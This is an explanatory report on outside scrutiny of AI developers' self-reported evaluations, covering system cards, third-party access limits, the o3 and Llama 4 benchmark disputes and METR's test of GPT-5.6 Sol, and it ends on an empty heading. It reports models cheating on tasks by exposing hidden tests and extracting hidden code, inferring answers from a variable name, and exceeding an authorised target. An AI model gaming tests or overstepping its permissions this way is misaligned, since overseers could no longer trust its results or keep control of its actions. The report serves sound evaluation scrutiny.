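# What triggers scrutiny of AI developers' self-reported safety evaluations

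## What developers publish about safety and who can check it

Companies that build general-purpose AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do under stated conditions, such as whether it can break into a hardened browser, or what it tends to do, such as whether it keeps within the permissions a user has given it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report results in a system card (some companies call it a model card), which is published with the model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous capabilities require the company to add stronger protections.

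Usually the developer designs, runs and scores the tests, and decides which results to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare a system card to a company's financial statements, which investors trust partly because an outside auditor has examined the books. They judged in January 2026 that such auditing did not yet exist for the most capable AI systems. Some outsiders run public tests on a released product, and a few get privileged access for days or weeks before launch, but a typical safety claim includes much that neither group can check.

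### From a test score to a release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on September 3, states, "In AI Self-Improvement, Astra does not reach our High threshold." AI self-improvement here means a model's ability to do AI research, such as finding bugs in experiments or training other models. High and Critical are the two capability levels in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

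Companies typically assess risk in two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading developers. They first test whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company's framework requires safeguards. If it has, they apply those safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A finding that the model has not crossed the threshold therefore ends the assessment for that category of risk.

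The work starts with capability tests, including five for AI self-improvement that OpenAI ran. In one, Astra had to fix 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. The other four asked it to write low-level code for OpenAI's hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an open-source model through further training, and solve data-science competition problems. OpenAI publishes a description of each test and Astra's results, but keeps the 41 bugs, their solutions and the hardware in-house. An outsider could rebuild something close to the two training tests, which use a single commercially available processor. OpenAI also warns that its scores are a lower bound, because better elicitation (more effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training) could reveal more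 capability.

OpenAI then has to judge what the scores mean. Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, which corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs, and OpenAI places this below its "indicative threshold" for High. The paragraph that reports the score doesn't state the threshold, and the section gives no rule for combining the five results into one verdict. OpenAI is more explicit about biology, where it bases several thresholds on human experts. For a set of virology questions, it used the scores of 36 experts to set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert, and reported 55.78% for Astra. Astra passed the threshold on three of four biology tests for the High level, but OpenAI suspects that two of those tests have become too easy to be informative, and it classified the model as High as a precaution. OpenAI has not published the internal discussions that led to such conclusions.

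The process stopped there for self-improvement, but it continued to safeguards for biology and for cybersecurity, where Astra reached Critical. OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards: training the model to refuse, automated monitors that block dangerous answers, action against suspicious accounts, and wider access for vetted users. It publishes some success rates, including a safety score of 0.998 out of 1 on the most severe biology prompts. It presents this as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report and withholds details that could help attackers. It also developed three detailed biological attack scenarios to test the safeguards against, which it showed only to selected outside parties.

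The last step is deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used the internal report to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public learns the outcome but does not see the full report or the group's deliberations. The published results can also change. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

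### Developers, contractors and independent bodies

In the debugging test, OpenAI supplied the tasks, ran them on its own model and reported the score. Paid contractors bring in outside skill, but the developer still decides what they test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveyed developers in July 2025, that it had paid some private consultants who tested its o3 model, and that payment did not depend on what they found. Four private organisations tested Astra for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI gave them a special testing interface and set the criteria for what counted as a jailbreak, and the four found none that met those criteria.

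An independent body chooses its own methods and can publish under its own name. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, did both with an earlier OpenAI model. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI switched off its biological content filters and suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the method. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research specialises in testing models for deception, including signs of scheming against the people who run them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with over 100 technical staff, tests models for dangers such as cyberattack and biological misuse, sometimes before release.

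Control over publication matters as much as payment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers could publish freely on the released model, but that pre-release results fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed its approval. It reproduced excerpts from testers' reports in its system cards and kept "the final say" over what went in, so readers see a version of the testers' findings there that OpenAI has approved.

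### Re-running a test, reviewing its method, auditing the company

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by purpose into those that confirm the developer's own work, those that test the same claim by other methods, and those that give the company expertise it lacks. Assessors can confirm the work by replicating it, reviewing its method or reviewing the whole safety argument. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, is broader because it covers the company as well as the model.

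| Kind of check | What the assessor does | What the assessor needs | What the assessor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Runs the developer's test again | The same or nearly the same model, exact prompts, scoring rules | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Methodology review | Examines whether the test measures the danger it stands for | Test designs, scoring rules, statistical methods | Errors that appear only when the test runs |
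| Holistic review | Follows the argument from test results to the safety conclusion | Risk analysis, test evidence, decision criteria | Safeguards that look sound on paper and fail in use |
| Audit | Verifies claims and practices against stated standards | Non-public evidence, such as records, staff interviews and model internals | Deliberate deception, unless access is very deep |

The Frontier Model Forum's example of when to re-run a test is similar to the Astra case: a developer reports that its model falls narrowly below a threshold for autonomous AI research. The capability section of OpenAI's Astra card includes outside evaluations for biology, by SecureBio, and for cybersecurity, by the security company Irregular, but none for self-improvement. In biology, OpenAI's run on virology questions supplied by SecureBio gave 55.78%, and SecureBio's own run of its virology test gave 57.8%.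 The similar scores show how a second run can offer reassurance, although refused questions were handled differently in the two runs, which is one of many choices that make scores hard to compare.

A reviewer examining the method would question the test's construct validity, or how well it measures what its designers want it to measure, rather than its score. OpenAI regards debugging as a likely early sign of growing research ability because it requires long searches through code but no new infrastructure. A sceptic could answer that choosing the right experiment matters more than fixing a broken one, and re-running the test would not settle that dispute.

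Other flaws in method are small and cannot be detected from the published scores. In one protein test, OpenAI gave the model five candidate molecules, only one of which bound to the target, and did not tell it how many did. Transcripts showed that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI is now retiring the test, partly for that reason.

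Brundage and colleagues define an audit as an outside party verifying a developer's safety and security claims and measuring its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public evidence. Audits cover how the company makes safety decisions, how it protects its models from theft and which systems it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by the level of assurance they provide. METR has been careful not to call its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. All of that work was under a non-disclosure agreement, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a release decision. METR's testers also never had the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further.

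### Why most claims go unchallenged

Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators have the same access as an ordinary customer. These evaluators test the product on sale, which may differ from the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that the developer tested. Companies alter models after release, and some substitute weaker versions without notice when their servers are overloaded. Early access does not remove the problem entirely. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on one "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate", so its report relies on OpenAI's assurance that the checkpoint was representative.

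Outsiders often can't see the test items either, which is reasonable because models can learn public items in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI thinks prior exposure may have inflated the result. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another published flaw and broke in using that. A private test avoids this problem, but outsiders can't re-run it.

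Some results are dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts the results of biology evaluations into those that can be public, those that only trusted experts should see and those that should stay private. It allows wider release only where there is high confidence that it creates no hazard. OpenAI withheld the names of a browser and an operating system that Astra had broken into, because some users might not yet have a patch. Companies also withhold details to protect commercial secrets, for instance when a test depends on infrastructure they cannot safely share. Brundage and colleagues accept that such reasons exist but think they explain only part of what companies leave out.

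Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra and narrowed the scope of its assessment, but received only four days. SecureBio bases its working rules on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation bodies. Under that standard, 20 business days or more are often necessary. The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time with Astra and could not complete its planned work on how well people can monitor the model when it acts as an agent. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Access is sometimes longer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest period of continuous access to o3 exceeded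 two weeks.

Checking also takes a lot of computing power and specialist labor. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used 200,000 processor-hours, or nearly 23 years on a single chip, not counting the computing power used by the attacking models. It recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set the human baseline for one biology test and 12 for another. Outside assessors generally have a fraction of the developers' computing budget, staff and tools, and the Frontier Model Forum itself lists time and computing resources among the obstacles to full replication.

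Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people do this work full-time, most of them in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK institute is unusually well funded, at £66 million a year. These groups have to choose which models to examine, and claims about the other models may get no expert scrutiny.

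Outside assessors rely on the developer's goodwill, because the law rarely requires developers to admit them. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent test for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. An assessor who publishes an unwelcome finding may not get early access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has acknowledged, NPR reports, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them, though it takes no other payment from AI companies and keeps control of its methods.

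Much of this testimony comes from people with a stake in the matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain from more outside checking. The paper describes how relying on developers' goodwill puts pressure on assessors to soften their findings, but it does not document a case of this happening. However, the developers' own industry body agrees with the paper about cost, secrecy and the shortage of qualified assessors, and the account of who controls publication comes from OpenAI.

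### The developers' case for testing in-house

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside checks complement internal testing but do not replace it. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them, and few experts can both draw out a model's full abilities and judge, say, a virology protocol. Staff also see more than outside testers do. For example, OpenAI staff who tested Astra by attacking it could read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and the internal policies behind its safeguards. OpenAI says this access made weaknesses easier to find. Outside testing can also create a security risk, because testers sometimes need a model with its protections removed, and a leak of such a model could do serious damage. The Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only what they need and to show that they can protect it.

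These are good reasons for developers to do most of the testing, but weaker reasons for nobody else to check it. Developers have more access than outsiders largely because they choose what to share. Their expertise does not remove their conflict of interest, since the company that judges whether a model is too risky to release also earns money from releasing it. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far below a dangerous threshold, but the developer's own tests usually establish how far below it a model is. If those tests wrongly place a model far below the threshold, the developer could skip the fuller check that would have caught the error.

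Security is the most serious of the three arguments, though other industries have found ways to manage the risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already let auditors examine their accounts and hired hackers test their networks under controlled terms. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of Astra without the usual biological refusals before releasing any version to the public.

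## Benchmark scores re-run by outsiders: o3 and Llama 4

In spring 2025, outsiders challenged two published scores within a week of the models' release. OpenAI had claimed a mathematics result for its o3 model, and Meta had claimed a high score for Llama 4 Maverick on a popular ranking. Both claims were about capability, and neither company offered them as evidence of safety. These cases show most clearly what makes a quick check possible, because the usual obstacles were absent. The people who re-ran the tests had the released model, controlled the test and could publish without the developer's approval.

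### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, introduced it in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model submits its answer as a short piece of Python code, so a program can mark it.

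OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The best earlier models had scored about 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the company's livestream that the result took "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computation on each answer. OpenAI also gave a second score for o3, 10% or less, but did not explain how the two differed.

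The public could not use o3 until mid-April 2025. Epoch then ran the released model on FrontierMath, and it scored about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch published the result on April 18.

Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest reasons for the gap. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which documents Epoch's method, lists three possible reasons, namely a stronger harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions), more computation, and a different set of problems. OpenAI gave a fourth reason, that it had changed the model.

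The problem set probably explains only part of the gap. Epoch thinks OpenAI may have used a set of 180 problems from November 2024, whereas Epoch used 290 problems from February 2025. The released model solved 10% of Epoch's set, or 29 problems. If that set included all 180 earlier problems, the model could have solved at most 29 of them, or 16%, which is still well short of 25%.

The harness is harder to assess because Epoch did not know what OpenAI's had allowed. Epoch's harness lets a model reason, run Python code and submit one answer within a limit on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit tenfold to one million tokens per problem because models were increasingly exceeding it, which implies that o3 had about 100,000 in April 2025. A model that needed more tokens to solve a hard problem would have failed it in Epoch's harness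 but might have solved it in OpenAI's.

Another test provides evidence about the model and its computation. ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds reasoning puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, tested both versions of o3 on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the December preview scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for the released model, 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, the model returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, but solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%. At the high setting it answered only 37 puzzles, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come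 back first.

In December, a huge increase in computation raised the preview's score by about 12 points. The lower-compute version of the preview beat the released model at its medium setting by about 23 points, a gap that reflects several changes. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, that the preview's level of computation was not available in the product, and that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Familiarity with the puzzles may account for some of the preview's lead. The same factors may not explain the drop on FrontierMath in the same proportions.

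Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes the company's explanation, given by Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Zhou said OpenAI had optimised the released version to cost less and be more useful in general, and that this could lead to different results from the December demonstration.

The December score was probably genuine for the system that OpenAI tested. ARC Prize had confirmed that the preview was unusually strong, and Chen had mentioned the heavy computation. However, customers never got that system, and nobody could have known from the announcement that the product would score less than half as high. Epoch could test only the product, so the 25% score is still self-reported.

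### OpenAI's stake in the test

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch, which had introduced the benchmark weeks earlier, disclosed this on the day of the o3 announcement but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return. A contractor for Epoch, writing as Meemi, raised the matter on the forum LessWrong in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Meemi believed most contractors had expected that the problems would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the answers.

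Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the problems and the solutions. The exception was a set of 50, still in preparation, whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Under the agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. Epoch asked before the benchmark's launch in November and received permission before the o3 announcement. It could have told contributors earlier that an AI company was paying for the work, and it conceded that it should have been more open with them.

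*AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that Epoch relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI staff denied that the company had used FrontierMath data in developing o3. The released model's 10% score would be unlikely if it had memorised the answers, but the score is little evidence of whether the preview had.

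Epoch later had a better way to check for memorised answers. In January 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, a set of especially hard problems it had added to the benchmark. OpenAI could see the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems in the test, and Epoch had held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). The held-back problems may have been easier, but training on the visible solutions should have made the model do better on the 28. The result is reassuring about GPT-5.2 Pro, but only indirectly about o3.

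Under its contract with OpenAI, Epoch AI kept the right to test any model and publish what it found, but it could not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Another institute that doubted both o3 scores would have needed OpenAI's consent to try the same problems.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta's claim was easier for outsiders to check, because people can download Llama models and run them on their own machines. The claim concerned Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by the organisation LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns these votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests,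 leaving ties aside. That is about 53% for a 20-point lead and 64% for a 100-point lead.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement said Maverick had "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison. That score put it in second place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled, because the model they could download did not seem better than those ranked below it. According to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, researchers then found in Meta's fine print that the company had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" and released a different one.

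Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to add the downloadable version and said that it was updating its policies. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. By April 11 LMArena had also ranked the downloadable version, which was in 32nd place according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

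Meta replied that it experimented with many variants, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was interested to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* called the answer somewhat evasive, but noted in Meta's favour that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta had therefore disclosed the difference, but most readers would miss it and reasonably take the score beside the name Maverick for that of the released model.

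### Publishing the best of 27

Meta had tested many more models on the Arena than the one it announced. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied the ranking using data from about two million contests. In a sample collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 unreleased Meta models in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on the Arena's separate image ranking. They counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The Arena did not require developers to publish these private models' scores, so a company could test many and announce only the best.

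Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena. They had complained to LMArena in November 2024 that one of Cohere's models appeared in too few contests, and that experience led them to begin the study. Their commercial interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but its central point is statistical and anyone can check it.

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. If a developer enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1300 and a standard error of 10 points, a variant chosen in advance will score 1300 on average, but the highest of the 27 scores will average about 1320, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. A developer that publishes the highest score will therefore overstate the model's score by about 20 points on average, even though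 the model is no better than the other 26.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score, standard error of 10 | Average excess in the best score, standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

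LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the difference between the copies is ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that the result depends on the assumed size of those differences. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That matches the table's bottom row at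 a standard error of 5. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, a developer needs about four times as many votes to halve this gain.

LMArena also argues that the excess disappears as new visitors vote. If the ranking pools old and new votes equally, a model chosen on 3,000 votes loses half of its undeserved lead after another 3,000, and the rest keeps shrinking. This is a good defence of the long-run ranking, but it is less helpful on launch day, when the developer announces the score and few new votes have come in.

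Luck of this size cannot plausibly explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. When Singh and colleagues tested two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the versions scored 38 points apart, with only nine other models between them. Voters probably preferred the customised Maverick to the released one. LMArena considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose, which is reasonable if the developer then releases that model. But the variant that wins the most votes on the Arena may not be the best at other work.

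The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may enter as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine. It also says it publishes results only for publicly available models, a condition the experimental Maverick had not met. Willison thought LMArena's first response missed the main issue, since a company could still test dozens of variants, release the highest-scoring one and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues proposed that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

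### Changes to the tests since 2025

LMArena announced a more modest remedy. If a developer has tested more than 10 models in parallel before release, LMArena will mark the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. The label warns readers when luck matters most, but the fresh votes don't remove the whole effect. If old and new votes count equally, a model chosen on 2,000 votes would still have about half of its undeserved lead when the label came off.

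Epoch AI changed its terms for working with developers. *What is Epoch* acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models, and commits Epoch to owning its future benchmarks and offering companies equal access. When xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish any result. It reported a score of 2% on Tier 4 and said that network errors had spoiled 8 of the 48 attempts. OpenAI has also given more detail with some later scores. It stated that GPT-5.2 Thinking could use Python when it scored 40.3% on the three easier tiers, which makes the figure easier to compare with an outside run.

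FrontierMath itself had a more basic fault: many of its problems contained errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems, one for an error in the marking program and the other for an error in the question. It then used AI to help review the whole benchmark. On May 11, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flagged errors were real. After human reviewers finished the work, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* recorded errors in 42% of problems in its June 12 update. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350.

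Comparing OpenAI's o3 score with Epoch's could not have exposed these errors, because a correct answer that conflicts with a faulty answer key is marked wrong in every run. Audits of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified found a similar weakness in its test cases. Correcting FrontierMath raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Both o3 percentages from the 2025 dispute therefore probably understated what each version could do, but the errors don't obviously explain the gap between them.

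## One evaluation, three results: GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR estimated how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). All three results came from the same model and the same tasks, whereas OpenAI and Epoch AI got different scores for o3 partly because they tested different versions of it.

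METR had better access than most outside testers. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint and a second version that METR calls "railfree", along with the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to running OpenAI's own Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. More access of this kind would not have let METR settle on one number, because the difficulty was deciding what to count.

### How METR fits a time horizon

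METR reports its result as a 50% time horizon, which is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the AI agent completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon might need only minutes for a task that would take a person two hours.

The method starts with a set of software tasks and an estimate of how long each takes a skilled person. The model attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve, to the results:

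P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P(t) is one half. METR fits the curve by finding the values of h and b that best match the recorded successes and failures. If h were 10 hours and b were 1, for example, the model would complete 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. METR repeats the fit on many random resamples of its data to get a 95% confidence interval.

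This works well when the suite contains tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of the data, and METR has to extrapolate to find h.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In some attempts, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness.

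| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Under these three rules, 20-hour tasks would be beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it and within it, respectively.

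Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the spread of results to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots.

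Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure is sensible because the model did not do the task as set, but it may understate the model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had existed. Counting it as success credits the model for work it avoided. Discarding the attempts makes the estimate too high if a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts are the ones it found easier. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get different results under all three rules.

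The confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty. The range of 5 to 40 hours shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample of tasks and attempts under the same scoring rule. The 270-hour estimate is far outside that range.

Cheating has less effect on a test with many questions. Anthropic (2026) improved its detection of cheating in February and found three more instances in Claude Opus 4.6's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions. The model's score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

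METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside check relied partly on the developer's own results. METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The organization worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions.

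### What a checkable standard has

A checkable standard has five properties: a defined quantity, a fixed procedure, a pass mark, a qualified independent tester and a known measurement error. For example, an inspector who checks a petrol pump knows what to measure, how to measure it and how large an error the law allows. The inspector doesn't work for the petrol station and uses a measuring vessel of known accuracy.

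Safety claims about AI models usually lack several of these. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows its users' and developers' intentions. One piece of evidence it gave was a new test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%.

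| Property | Petrol pump | OpenAI's claim about Astra, as worded in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Volume of fuel | How often the model goes beyond its authorised target in one kind of task |
| Fixed procedure | The same measurement at every pump | A new test; Sol ran without production safeguards, and the wording leaves Astra's conditions open |
| Pass mark | A legal tolerance | None; OpenAI compares Astra with Sol |
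| Qualified independent tester | An official inspector | OpenAI ran the test itself |
| Known error | The accuracy of the measuring vessel | No margin of error beside the 0% |

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims the result supports. OpenAI's test supports the claim that Astra overreached less often than Sol in that setting. The much broader claim that Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model needs other evidence.

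What 0% means also depends on the number of runs. If a model never oversteps in 20 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 clean runs the upper limit is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%.

### What refusal rates leave out

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) acknowledges that developers use the word "safer" loosely. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the new model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

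Anthropic's main example is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but would fail to direct a person in crisis to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as saying that in such a case "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

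Single-question refusal tests can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a simulated user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. No single question looks dangerous, so Anthropic judges the whole conversation and fails the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. A model that handled 98% of messages well would pass only 82% of ten-message conversations, assuming its mistakes were independent.

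Weak construct validity of this kind is a wider problem in AI research. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led by Andrew Bean, examined 445 benchmark articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. It warns that when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to the property it is meant to measure, the results can lead to unsupported scientific claims and poorly supported policy. It also includes a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

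Benchmarks labelled "safety" also measure several different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Developers who combine such benchmarks into one safety score can change the ranking of models by choosing a different mix, even if every individual result is correct.

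The same problem affects the biology tests in developers' system cards. Epoch AI concluded that these tests don't provide strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections, because the results made the danger plausible and left much unknown. Results from a test with weak construct validity can justify caution even when they are poor grounds for announcing that a model is safe.

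### One model, two harnesses

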